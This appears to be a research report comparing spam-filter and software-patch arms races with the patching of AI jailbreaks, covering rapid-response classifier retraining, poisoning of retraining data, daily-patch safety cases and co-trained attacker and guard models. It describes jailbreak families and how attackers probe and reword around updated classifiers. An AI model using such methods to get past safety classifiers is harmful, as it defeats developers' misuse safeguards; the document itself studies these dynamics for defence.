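Early spam filters used rules that people wrote by hand. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002), a programmer, describes spending six months writing such rules and finding that stricter ones blocked more legitimate messages. A rule that looked only for the word "click" would have caught about 80 per cent of the spam Graham had collected, along with 1.2 per cent of the legitimate mail. The alternative was a Bayesian filter, which estimates from examples how strongly each word suggests spam.

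Graham started with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. Let *s* be the number of times a word occurs in the spam, divided by the number of spam messages, and let *h* be the same figure for legitimate mail. The word's spam probability is

*p* = *s* / (*s* + 2*h*)

The factor of 2 makes the filter more lenient, which is desirable because losing a legitimate message is much worse than receiving spam. If "unsecured" occurs 200 times in the spam and 10 times in the legitimate mail, *s* is 0.05, *h* is 0.0025 and *p* is about 0.91. Graham kept every probability between 0.01 and 0.99, and assigned 0.4 to words that were new to the filter.

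To score a new message, the filter takes the 15 words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

*P* = Π*p* / (Π*p* + Π(1 − *p*))

where Π means multiplying the figures for all the words together. The filter treats the message as spam if *P* is above 0.9. For example, a very short message might contain three telling words, each with a probability of 0.9. Its score is 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.001), or 0.999. Suppose the spammer then adds ordinary words that each have a probability of 0.1:

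| Innocent words added | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | Blocked |
| 1 | 0.988 | Blocked |
| 2 | 0.900 | Delivered |
| 3 | 0.500 | Delivered |

Each innocent word cancels out one suspicious word. With two of them the score is exactly 0.9, which is no longer above the threshold.

If each spam filter learns from its owner's mail, different filters will treat different words as signs of legitimate mail, so a spammer can't adjust one message to get past them all. One spam message got past Graham's filter because it contained "perl", "python" and "morris". Graham specialised in programming languages and had a friend called Morris, but for most people those words would have been neutral. An AI developer's classifier, by contrast, usually treats most users alike, so a jailbreak that gets past it for one person will probably do so for many others.

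Retraining can also make a spammer's trick backfire. Once spammers start misspelling a suspicious word to get it past filters, the misspelling becomes stronger evidence of spam than the word itself, because hardly anyone else writes it. Graham expected filters to leave spammers with little more than a neutral sentence and a link. On this view, patches make attacks plainer, which weakens the sales pitch.

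### Fifty-five tricks, far fewer purposes

From January 2003, the consultant John Graham-Cumming collected the tricks that spammers used in the bodies of their messages. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *SPUTR*, counted 55 after three years and sorted them by purpose. Two of the seven purposes had little to do with filters: hiding from the recipient where a link led, and telling the spammer that someone had opened the message. The other five were:

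- disguising suspicious words
- adding innocent words
- adding random material so that copies don't match
- stopping the filter from splitting the text into words
- disguising links so that filters can't check them against a blacklist

About a third of the tricks disguised suspicious words. Under this report's definitions, the five purposes are closer to families than the 55 tricks are. Some tricks differed only in the kind of code they used, and three names on the list repeated other entries.

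New tricks seemed to appear more slowly in the last quarter of each year. Graham-Cumming suggested that spammers were busy with Christmas campaigns and had less time to modify their software. If so, the rate of invention depended on spammers' schedules as well as on filters.

Hulten and colleagues (2004) measured how often spammers used such tricks by comparing two sets of spam from Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, collected about a year apart. Volunteers had classified the messages by hand. According to notes on their talk published by Apache (2004), the foundation behind the SpamAssassin filter, the average spam message used 1.33 tricks in 2003 and 1.73 in 2004. The share of spam with added links to respectable websites rose from zero to 10 per cent. The note-taker saw this trick as an attack on a service that checked links against a list of known spam sites, so it is a good candidate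 for one that spammers adopted because of a defence. However, the notes give no sample size, and two snapshots can't show whether the trick came before or after the service.

The order of events is clearer in another case from Hotmail. In 2003, 5 per cent of its spam used a particular code to write ordinary letters. Filters began to detect this, and by 2004 the trick had vanished. Over the same period, the share of spam that broke up words with hidden tags rose from 7 to 15 per cent. Spammers could do that in many ways, some of them difficult to detect. Both tricks were already in use in 2003, so the filters seem to have changed which one was popular without spammers having to invent a new one.

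### Do tricks die out because filters catch them?

Pu and Webb (2006) studied spam over a longer period in *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques*. They ran archived spam through SpamAssassin, a free filter that applies hundreds of tests, each for one feature of a message. They sorted the features into those that died out, those that persisted and those with a mixed pattern. Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated the study on 169,274 messages from July 2003 to August 2007.

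| | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Average messages a month | 38,889 | 3,385 |
| Features that died out | 236 | 316 |
| Features that persisted | 64 | 197 |
| Mixed pattern | 195 | 111 |

About half the features died out in both studies, but the results are hard to compare. They used different versions of SpamAssassin, and Irwin and Friedman had to devise their own sorting rules because Pu and Webb hadn't published theirs. Irwin and Friedman also counted a feature as extinct if it was absent throughout, so their 316 extinctions may include tricks that never appeared in their data.

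Neither set of totals shows whether filters caused the extinctions. Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, tested this by running 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010 through six releases of SpamAssassin, dated 2002 to 2009. They could then see how common each feature was before and after the first release that detected it. Most became rarer, but some became more common:

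| Feature | First detected | Share of spam before (%) | Share after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake message ID in the style of Microsoft Outlook | 2003 | 23 | 1 |
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23 | 4 |
| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13 | 1 |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1 | 5 |
| Sending computer named with four numbers | 2007 | 2 | 9 |

Most of the features that died out were easy to remove. A spammer can stop writing in capitals immediately, with little loss. Of the ten features that Guerra and colleagues list as persisting, five concern the name a computer gives when it connects to deliver mail. These may have lasted because spammers increasingly sent mail through hijacked computers, and hiding that takes more than editing the message. Nick Feamster, who studied spam at Georgia Tech, similarly argued that spammers can change their wording more easily than defenders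 can build filters, but find it harder to change how their messages travel across the network.

Guerra and colleagues conclude that spammers notice when filters detect a tactic and then use that tactic less. The dates only partly support this. One of their examples is the use of web-page code to disguise words. Pu and Webb had found that this trick began to decline at the end of 2003, but SpamAssassin first included rules against it about six months later, in June 2004, so those rules could not have started the decline. Other filters may have caught the trick sooner.

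SpamAssassin's developers also write rules for the spam they are seeing, so they are more likely to write a rule against a popular trick. Apart from the 2002 release, which had no earlier release to compare it with, each release was the best match for spam from the year before it came out. Many tricks may therefore have been near their peak when a rule against them appeared, and might have declined without it.

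Many spammers didn't seem to react. About 41 per cent of the messages belonged to a group that every release, even the one from 2002, caught more often than not. Guerra and colleagues suggest that the senders were using old software or still believed their methods worked. Some spam from 2010 also matched the 2007 release better than the 2009 one, which had dropped 253 rules. Spammers may have gone back to tricks that the newest filter no longer looked for, much as the old Inception jailbreak reportedly worked again on Claude in 2026.

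### The rise and fall of image spam

Image spam puts the sales pitch in a picture. A filter that checks the words in a message finds none, or only harmless ones that the spammer has added around the picture. Graham-Cumming listed this trick in January 2003, but it stayed rare until 2006. The table combines figures from the security company IronPort, reported in Graham-Cumming's *The rise and rise of image-based spam* (2006), with figures from Symantec's *Spam Monthly Report, June 2007* (2007) and the following month's report (2007). The last column gives the effective number of families, counting image spam as one family and all other spam as another.

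| Month | Image spam (% of all spam) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| June 2005 | 1 | 1.1 |
| June 2006 | 16 | 1.6 |
| January 2007 | 52 | 2.0 |
| March 2007 | 37 | 1.9 |
| April 2007 | 27 | 1.8 |
| May 2007 | 16 | 1.6 |
| June 2007 | 14.5 | 1.5 |

Two families are far too few to describe all spam, and companies measured spam differently. But the table shows that variety can nearly double because many people adopt an old trick, and that it can fall back within months.

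Some filters compared each picture's fingerprint with the fingerprints of known spam images. Spammers responded by adding random dots, which gave every copy a different fingerprint. InternetNews' *Image-based Spam on the Rise* quotes a researcher who had seen underground sellers offering software that could randomise pictures fast enough to send millions an hour.

In early 2006 developers announced SpamAssassin add-ons that used optical character recognition (OCR) to read text in pictures. Spammers were already cutting pictures into pieces, and at about the same time they began drawing lines across the letters. By August they were hiding the real picture among animated frames of noise. One later version split the picture's pixels between two frames so that neither was readable alone, but developers updated the OCR add-on to merge the frames first. In *Fighting image spam*, Edge (2006) thought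 that spammers were testing their messages on SpamAssassin before sending them, as malware writers did with antivirus scanners. Nearly all these disguises were variants, because they still relied on the filter's inability to read text in a picture.

Filter makers also looked for signs of the disguise itself, such as unusual colours or animation. In November 2006 Graham-Cumming judged that existing methods were working against image spam. Yet image spam's share of all spam peaked two months later, at more than half. Email providers may have taken time to install the better filters. Spammers may also have sent more because less was getting through. Scientific American's *Spam*, an excerpt from a history of the subject, describes this response to filtering.

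There are several plausible reasons why spammers then dropped it:

- Better filters may have made it less effective. A director at the security company Marshal suggested this in techpartner.news' *The end of image spam*. OCR probably wasn't the main reason, because Kaspersky (2012), in *Wham Spam Thank You Ma'am*, writes that it never really caught on in spam filters.
- Pictures are expensive to send. Help Net Security's *Spam statistics* reports that 84 per cent of image spam was between 10 and 50 kilobytes, while most spam in the winter of 2007–08 was between 2 and 5. A spammer could send five plain messages of 4 kilobytes for every picture of 20.
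- The disguises put off customers. Graham-Cumming noted that spammers gave up on fonts that were hard for software to read, presumably because people couldn't read them either.

These reasons reinforce one another, because a better filter forces spammers to distort the picture more, which makes it less persuasive, and to send more copies, which makes the picture's size more of a burden. A filter can therefore end a trick without catching every example, as long as evading it makes the trick not worth using.

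The decline in image spam didn't reduce spam overall. Symantec found that spam still made up about 65 per cent of email in May and June 2007. Some spammers linked to pictures on websites instead of attaching them, and others put the text in PDF files. According to eWeek's *Spam and the Housing Bust*, PDF spam appeared in June, peaked at nearly 20 per cent of all spam and fell below 1 per cent by the end of August. Google's *1 billion messages not served* (2007) also mentions spam in documents and spreadsheets. Like image spam, these attachments relied on the fact that filters couldn't easily read their contents.

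PDF spam came and went in about three months, much faster than image spam. Filter makers may have learned to respond faster, or the trick may have been weaker from the start because recipients had to open a file to see the advertisement. Either way, the faster cycle didn't produce a new way of deceiving filters, since spammers had only moved the text into another type of file.

By 2008 many spammers had simplified their spam to short messages with web links, according to an IBM report covered by IT Business, much as Graham had predicted six years earlier. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, had also forecast simpler spam with less trickery, but admitted that it was arriving more slowly than expected. Image spam did return, however, with IBM seeing a new wave in December 2013, nearly five years after the previous one.

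### A game with costs

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes the contest between filter and spammer as a game in which each side chooses its best reply to the other. The filter gains a point for each message it classifies correctly, loses one for each spam message it misses, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for blocking a legitimate message. The spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through, but loses points for every change made to disguise it.

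The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that will get the message past the filter, and makes them only if

total cost of the changes < gain from getting through

Suppose that a message scores 6 units over the filter's threshold and each added innocent word lowers the score by half a unit. The spammer needs 12 words to get the message through, which would gain 20 points. If each word subtracts 1 point from that gain, the spammer still comes out 8 points ahead and adds the words. If each word subtracts 2 points, the total of 24 exceeds the gain, so the spammer leaves the message as it is and the filter blocks it, even though the spammer still knows the trick.

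The filter can then work backwards from a message that looks innocent, identifying the spam messages that the spammer could have turned into it and estimating how likely each one was. A message that barely passes becomes suspicious, because each change takes effort and a spammer will stop as soon as the message passes.

Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The table shows how many spam messages got through when the penalty for blocking a legitimate message was 10.

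| What the spammer could do | Missed by an ordinary filter | Missed by a filter that expected the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | Not tested |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters of words | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words defeated the ordinary filter completely, but the filter designed to counter such attacks did as well as if the spammer had changed nothing. Replacing words with synonyms fooled the ordinary filter less often because most words have few substitutes. The second filter had more trouble with synonyms than with added words, probably because synonyms replace the words that identify a message as spam, while added words leave them in place. Restricting what attackers can do may therefore reduce the number of successful attacks and make the remaining ones harder to catch.

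These results depend on strong assumptions. The filter was designed with knowledge of how much each change would burden the spammer, and the spammer knew exactly how the original filter worked. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called this perfect knowledge unrealistic. Real spammers have to learn how a filter works by sending or testing messages, and a defender can make that harder.

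Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for repeated rounds, with the spammer only able to add words. It never settled, and the filter's average score alternated between two values. The spammer added the most innocent-looking words, and the retrained filter learned to associate them with spam. Once the spammer dropped those words, they began to look innocent again, and the spammer returned to them.

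In a game like this, retraining the filter twice as often would only make the spammer change words twice as often. But the spammer in this model cannot invent a new kind of attack, so the result applies only to attackers who stick to tricks they already know.

Software has long made spam easier to reword. American Scientist's *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* explains how a program could generate endless random misspellings. A language model can write a fluent new message for every recipient. In Dalvi and colleagues' game, such easy rewording would make almost every message worth disguising. But if the model changes only the wording, it produces more variants of the same trick.

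### Pressure on payments

Spammers can usually change a message easily, but those selling something also need a way to collect money. Levchenko and colleagues found in *Click Trajectories* (2011) that a few banks handled payment for most goods advertised in spam. A thousand versions of an advertisement may therefore all lead to an account at the same bank.

If that bank closes the account, all the versions stop earning money at once, including any that filters have never seen. The seller then has to find another bank willing to take them on, and can't test hundreds of banks in secret the way a spammer tests wording. In Dalvi and colleagues' terms, switching banks costs much more than adding a word, so it should lead more sellers to give up and fewer to produce variants.

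Filters also reduce spammers' income, but spammers can make up for some of the loss by sending more mail, which they can't do when a bank account is closed. Graham calculated that blocking 95 per cent of spam would make it 20 times as expensive to reach the same number of people, and thought that few spammers had margins large enough to absorb this. Yet CIO Insight's *Good and Bad News on Spam* describes a study in which researchers took control of part of a spam network and found that one response per 12.5 million messages could still be profitable. At the $200 per million messages that Graham gave as the lowest price in 2002, each response would have cost $2,500. Sending must have become far cheaper by then for such a business to be profitable, which would have offset much of the extra cost of filters.

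Sellers can still look for other ways to get paid, and some spam doesn't need a payment system. In stock scams, a common use of image spam, spammers try to persuade people to buy shares that the spammers may already own. The victims buy through their own brokers, so no bank handles a sale for the spammer.

The same limits would apply to jailbreaks. A payment company could cut off a service that sells access to a jailbroken chatbot. Like Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139, this would put pressure on the business without blocking any prompts. But WormGPT's buyers paid in cryptocurrency, which doesn't depend on a seller's bank in the same way, and the people who posted DAN prompts for fun weren't selling anything.

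## Software patches that show attackers where the flaw is

Spammers and malware writers usually learn little from a defender's update except that an old trick has stopped working. Attackers can learn much more from a patch for ordinary software, because it changes the faulty part of a program and may leave the rest alone. Anyone who has both versions can compare them to look for the flaw. Someone who knew of no flaw before the patch may therefore be able to attack one afterwards, which differs from replacing an attack that the patch has blocked.

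### From a fix to an attack

Suppose a program fails when someone enters a name longer than 64 characters, and the developer fixes it by adding a check that rejects longer names. An attacker who compares the two versions finds the new check and infers that the old version mishandles long names. The attacker then has to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do harm, and this can take much longer than finding the flaw. The exploit will work on any computer whose owner hasn't installed the fix.

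Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues (2008), in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, automated part of this process. They generated exploits for five Microsoft programs from Windows Update patches, in many cases within minutes. Errata Security objected in *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) that these were not working attacks, because the method automated only one of many steps and only in certain cases. It added that hackers had been studying patches by hand for some time. Neither disputed that patches reveal flaws, but they disagreed about how much work remains after an attacker has read one.

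Whether that work is worthwhile depends on how quickly people install the patch. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, describe an attacker who picks computers at random. With slightly different symbols, the attacker goes ahead if

*k*(*vn*(1 − *θ*) − *c*) > *C*

where *k* is the number of attacks the attacker can launch, *v* the value of each success, *n* the share of computers that have the flaw, *θ* the share of those that have the patch, *c* the cost of each attempt and *C* the one-off cost of a working exploit.

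For example, suppose an attacker can launch 10,000 attacks at 1 cent each, half of all computers have the flaw, and each success is worth $1. Before the patch, the attacks would earn $4,900 after the cost of sending them, so the attacker won't bother if an exploit costs $10,000 to develop. If the patch reveals enough to cut that cost to $2,000, attacking is profitable until 58 per cent of the affected computers have the patch. Brumley and colleagues worried about this period because Windows Update delivered patches to different users over a long time, and those who received one early could attack those still waiting.

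### Attacks on 14 decoy computers

Arora and colleagues looked for this effect in records from 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users. The records cover nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. They chose 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted attempts to exploit each one by matching network traffic to the signatures of known attacks. They found attempts to exploit only 44 of the flaws.

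They then compared how attack rates changed from one period to the next for flaws that were secret, public without a patch, or public with a patch.

| Event | Reported change in attacks per computer per day | Standard error | Change after correcting a likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a secret flaw without a patch | +0.74 | 0.33 | +0.25 |
| Patching a flaw that was already public | −0.48 | 0.24 | About 0 |
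| Patching a secret flaw | +0.25 | 0.20 | +0.25 |

The last column is recalculated from the averages that Arora and colleagues give for each period. Attacks on public flaws without a patch fell from 2.24 to 0.28 a day between the third and fourth periods, but their calculation appears to count this as a rise of 1.96. Reversing the sign removes the apparent benefit of patching a known flaw.

The estimate for patching a secret flaw is the most relevant, because such a patch gives attackers new information. The estimate is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Nearly all of the estimated effect comes from one pair of periods, in which attacks on secret flaws dropped from 2.38 to 0.11 a day while attacks on patched flaws barely changed. If attackers had rushed to exploit new patches, attacks on patched flaws would have risen.

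The study's regressions give conflicting results on whether patched flaws attract more attacks than public flaws without a patch. In one that adjusts for fixed differences between flaws, patched flaws attract 0.28 more attacks a day than secret ones and 0.17 more than public ones without a patch. In another that also adjusts for the time since each event, the unpatched public flaws attract more.

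The timing of first attacks is more suggestive. Attackers took an average of 16 days to attack a flaw published with a patch and 40 days to attack one published without one. We would expect this difference if patches helped people write exploits. But developers may also be quickest to patch flaws in popular software, which attackers would probably target first anyway.

All these figures measure the number of attacks, not their variety. A method that recognises attacks by known signatures would miss a truly new technique, so the study can't show whether patches make attacks more varied.

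### Eleven million Windows computers

Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, used far more data, drawn from 11 million Windows computers running Symantec's security products. For each known flaw, they identified malicious files that exploited it, then searched old download records for the same files. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before the public knew about them, for an average of 312 days.

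After these flaws became public, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, and the number of different malicious files detected each day rose by a factor of between 183 and 85,000. The study measures changes after disclosure rather than patching, although developers often release a patch on the same day or soon afterwards.

The size of the increase is uncertain because the researchers counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections after it. Symantec could detect many more of these attacks once it had written signatures for them. Attackers had also exploited all 18 flaws before they were patched, so later attackers may have copied those exploits instead of studying the fixes.

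Bilge and Dumitras doubt that repacking alone explains so many new files. They think it more likely that criminals put proven exploits into other malware. Many malicious programs would then use the same exploits, so in this report's terms the study found more attacks and variants. It didn't examine the techniques inside the files, so it doesn't show whether any were new.

An expected patch can also lead attackers to use an existing exploit sooner. In 2011 attackers sent the file they had used against the security company RSA to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw became public. Bilge and Dumitras present this as an anecdotal sign that attackers hurry to use an exploit while it still works. If so, attacks can increase around the time of a patch even when no one has learned anything from the patch itself.

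### AI agents that read each other's repairs

In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (October 2026), Heldt, Turk and colleagues tested AI agents on flaws with no public description or fix, so that the agents couldn't look up the answer. In one experiment, agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took turns attacking and repairing five pieces of software. The attacker could read the defender's changes, and the defender could see the attacker's exploits.

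The defender changed the code in 117 of the rounds in which it moved first, and the attacker won 115 of those 117. In one round that the researchers reviewed in detail, a test confirmed that the repair had stopped the original exploit. The attacker then read the patch, and an attack succeeded in a later test.

However, the attacker also won if the repair broke the program or failed to build, and the researchers reviewed only five rounds closely enough to tell these wins from the others. Poor repairs may account for many of the wins. In a separate test of seven AI systems, the average repair score was zero for two of the five pieces of software.

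The rounds are not independent either. Each one continued with the same agents' sessions and altered software, so an attacker that found a good approach could reuse it in the next. The 115 wins are therefore much weaker evidence than 115 wins in separate contests would be. Nearly half of the 117 rounds also involved a single piece of software.

Other tests checked whether a different exploit worked once the defender had stopped the original. At least one did in 92 of 524 cases (18 per cent). These cases also overlap, and some involve unfinished repairs. They suggest that a repair can block one exploit but fail to block others, much as a jailbreak patch may stop one wording and miss another.

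Measuring what attackers gain from reading a patch requires a second group of attackers who can't see it. Heldt and colleagues had no such group, and they didn't sort the later exploits by technique. The reviewed round shows that an agent can get around a repair it has read. It doesn't show whether the agent needed to read the repair or whether its new attack used a different technique.

### The emergency PHP fixes

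The programming language PHP runs about 70 per cent of websites. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that researchers found several bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. In 2026 a team at the company Calif, with help from AI, built working exploits. The team told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and word of the flaws leaked before the fix was ready.

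Many people expected a wave of attacks on sites that were slow to update. The table combines reports from *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026); *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026); *PHP2Shell in the wild* (OffSeq, 2026); *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026); *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK); and *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026).

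| Date in October 2026 | What observers reported |
|---|---|
| 17 | Amazon's decoys recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 | OffSeq's decoys received one kind of suspicious request, about 16 hours before the fix |
| 21 | The PHP team released the fix at about 14:00 UTC, and a second kind of request reached OffSeq at 16:21 |
| 22 | Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked |
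| 26 | Another set of decoys had logged over 50,000 requests from more than 600 addresses, and a researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks on a decoy set up to be easy to exploit |
| 28 | Corvin reported that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and reached a network linked to the US government |

The second kind of request that OffSeq saw is the best candidate for an attack that the patch made possible. It arrived a little over two hours after the fix and used strategies named in the official advisory. Its main feature had not appeared on the company's decoys in the previous six weeks. But the leak had already given people several days to work on the flaws, and the advisory may have been more useful to attackers than the patch because it explained the problem in words.

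Knowing where the flaws were did not make them easy to exploit. Five days after the fix, SC Media UK found no sign of mass exploitation, and the security company Unit 42 had withdrawn a claim linking an attack on a European government agency to the flaws. Another company, Trail of Bits, said it had a reliable exploit but kept it private. Whittaker concluded on 30 October that website owners had largely escaped mass hacking. The break-ins Corvin reported are compatible with this, because a few capable attackers can succeed even if most fail. Whittaker's conclusion also supports Errata Security's point from 2008 that attackers still have much of the work to do after a patch is released.

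Reports of related flaws also followed the fix. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, described one on 26 October. Four weeks later, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported another that reopened the route the patch was meant to close. The publicity probably led more people to examine that part of PHP, although some researchers may have found these flaws before the patch. An attack that reaches the same weak point through a neighbouring flaw is closer to a variant of the original attack than to a new family of attacks, so the PHP case is good evidence of more attacks after a patch but little evidence that attacks became more varied.

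### Why hosted AI models reveal less

Claude and ChatGPT run on their developers' computers, so outsiders can't compare the old and new versions of a model or its classifiers. A patch to a hosted model also usually reaches everyone at once. In the formula from Arora and colleagues, *θ* then immediately becomes 1, and an exploit for the old version earns nothing, however little it cost to develop.

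Another difference is that someone attacking an old version of PHP needs other people to keep running it, while a jailbreaker sends requests to the model directly and so needs access to the old version. Programmers could still use an old version of GPT-3.5 in 2023, and anyone can keep using a saved copy of an open-weight model. In both cases the old jailbreak still works, so the jailbreaker doesn't need to learn anything from the patch.

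Other companies' models are the closest equivalent to unpatched computers. The Inception jailbreak worked on several developers' chatbots. If one developer fixes an attack like that and describes it publicly, readers can try it on the others, much as PHP attackers could use the advisory. The attack would then be displaced to other models.

A refusal still gives some information. If a prompt worked yesterday and fails today, that suggests something changed, although chatbots are inconsistent enough for one failure to mean little. Each yes-or-no answer can at best rule out half of the possible explanations, so an attacker with 1,000 equally likely explanations would need about ten perfectly chosen and perfectly reliable tests to find the right one, and many more in practice. Notices like Fable 5's make each result easier to interpret. But unlike someone comparing two versions of a program at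 home, the attacker has to run these tests where the developer can see them.

A refusal from a patched model reveals something about the new defence, while a software patch mainly reveals a weakness in the old version. That information can help attackers get past the patched model, so they have a reason to change the prompt, even if they only reword it. Frequent updates may make this harder, because refusals from last week's classifier could be misleading about this week's. With downloaded software, each extra patch gives attackers another clue they can use against people who haven't installed it yet.

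## Experiments in which the defender updates and the attacker replies

Researchers who control both the attack and the defense can decide when the defender updates and record every failed attack. But an experiment shows how patches affect the invention of new attacks only if the attackers try again after the update, and in some well-known studies they don't.

### Retraining a filter from one example

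Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether a developer could block a whole group of jailbreaks after seeing just one of them. They used six published attack methods, including ciphers, requests nested inside another task, and conversations that approach a forbidden topic gradually. Their best defence worked like this:

1. The developer sees one successful jailbreak from each method.
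2. A language model writes up to 1,000 imitations for each method, keeping the style but changing the harmful request.
3. The developer adds an equal number of harmless prompts and retrains the filter that reads users' messages.
4. The developer adjusts the filter's threshold to keep refusals of harmless prompts near their old level.

Averaged over three target models, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks from the same methods and more than 15 for altered versions of those methods. Training the filter on the imitations as well as the original examples accounted for a large part of this, cutting the average success rate across both sets of attacks from 12 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

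Attackers have a good reason to reword an old attack, because the update cuts the success rate 240-fold if they repeat it but only 15-fold if they alter it. If the attack worked 60 per cent of the time before the update, repeating it would now work 0.25 per cent of the time, or once in 400 attempts on average, while an altered version would work 4 per cent of the time, or once in 25. Altering the attack therefore takes a sixteenth as many attempts as repeating it.

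Most of the altered attacks were variants under this report's definitions. For example, the filter was trained on requests in two simple codes and then tested on a third. A few attacks combined families, such as a gradual conversation with every message in code. But the filter had an example of each of the six methods before the test began, so the 15-fold figure doesn't measure protection against a new family. Testing the filter on a method left out of its training would have come closer to measuring that.

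As with the weekly detector that Piet and colleagues trained, nobody chose a new approach after each update. If one of the six methods stopped working, the program running it couldn't switch to another. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who knew about the defence might design attacks around it, and leave this to further research.

When Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of earlier attackers' prompts, the success rate of later prompts fell about 21-fold. That is much closer to 15-fold than to 240-fold, as expected if the later prompts only partly resembled the earlier ones. *Rapid Poison* (2026), which reports that Anthropic's safeguards use the method, found that attackers could contaminate the examples a filter learns from and so make the next version worse. This attack works only if the defender retrains on attackers' material, so frequent patching can create a new weakness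 as well as close old ones. However, the evidence comes from researchers and doesn't show that anyone has attacked a real developer this way.

### Patching every 24 hours

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer could argue that its safeguards, including fast patches, keep a dangerous model safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk stays below some limit. The paper's hypothetical developer learns of jailbreaks from its own filters, the internet and a bounty programme, and updates its model and filters every 24 hours. That pace is at the fast end of what Anthropic expected for its classifiers in 2025.

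The argument relies on attackers being unable to use many answers in a day. Clymer and colleagues imagine a novice whose project takes at least two weeks and who can't benefit from more than three forbidden answers a day, because the rest of the time goes on other work. If a jailbreak lasts *d* days from its first use and the attacker can use *u* answers a day, it yields *d* × *u* answers. A project that needs *R* answers therefore requires

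*R* / (*d* × *u*)

jailbreaks, rounded up. The table applies this to an invented project that needs 60 answers at three a day. It assumes that the first jailbreak takes 10 hours to find.

| Days until the patch | Answers per jailbreak | Jailbreaks needed | Hours of searching if each replacement takes 10 hours | Hours of searching if rewording takes half an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
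| 10 | 30 | 2 | 20 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 15 | 4 | 40 | 11.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 20 | 200 | 19.5 |

Daily patches make the attacker search 20 times as long if each patch forces them to invent a new jailbreak, but only about twice as long if rewording an old one is enough. With rewording, the attacker uses 20 jailbreaks, of which 19 are variants of the first, so faster patching would produce many more recorded attacks but no more variety. If each patch requires a new invention, many novices would presumably give up well before 200 hours, so there might be few new families in that case either.

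The table measures time from a jailbreak's first use, but a developer can start its 24-hour cycle only once it knows about the jailbreak. A private jailbreak that someone uses three times a day could go unnoticed for weeks. The argument also fails if an attacker can use all 60 answers in one day, because a single jailbreak would be enough even with daily patches. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is hard to justify when a few requests could cause serious harm.

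They also propose a way to test patching on a model for which jailbreaks are rare. When a tester finds one, the developer makes *N* altered copies of it and gives them to *N* testers, who keep attacking as the developer patches them. One discovery provides many observations of what happens next. During the test, the developer patches after 24 hours or three successful requests, whichever comes first, because testers with a prepared list of requests can use a jailbreak much faster than a real attacker would.

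Clymer and colleagues designed this test to measure how well patching limits harmful requests, but didn't run it. A developer who ran it and also recorded the family of each tester's next attack would come close to measuring whether patches lead to invention. The result might underestimate invention, though, because testers who start with a nearly working jailbreak have an unusually good reason to reword it.

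### Attacking and defending models that train together

An attacking model can reply to every update because it can keep trying for thousands of attempts. In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained attackers and defenders against each other in this way. They mainly studied hidden weaknesses in software, but they applied the same method to jailbreaks.

The researchers trained four attacking models and four guards, each a small modification of the same language model. An attacker rewrote a forbidden request and received a reward only if the new prompt stayed on topic and drew a harmful answer from a separate model. The reward was larger if the guards had rated the prompt harmless. The guards received rewards for blocking harmful prompts and allowing harmless ones. One side trained while the other stayed fixed, and then they swapped. At regular intervals, the researchers replaced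 the weakest model on each side with an altered copy of a stronger one or a blend of two. The score used to rank the models was higher for those that behaved differently from the others on their side.

Without a guard, 36.0 per cent of the 1,725 test prompts led to a harmful answer. The best new guard, which had not trained on these prompts, reduced this to 4.6 per cent, compared with 8.9 per cent for WildGuard, an existing guard of the same size. About half the prompts were harmless, so the success rates among harmful prompts alone were roughly twice as high.

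The attackers improved too. During training, their success rate against the original guards rose from 14 to 41 per cent, but their success rate against the latest guards stayed around 11 per cent. The second figure alone doesn't show that both sides were changing.

| Guard facing the final attackers | Attacks that worked (%) |
|---|---|
| New guard, a quarter of the way through training | 38.2 |
| New guard, halfway through | 31.5 |
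| WildGuard | 27.8 |
| Guard trained against attackers that never changed | 18.6 |
| New guard, at the end | 9.3 |

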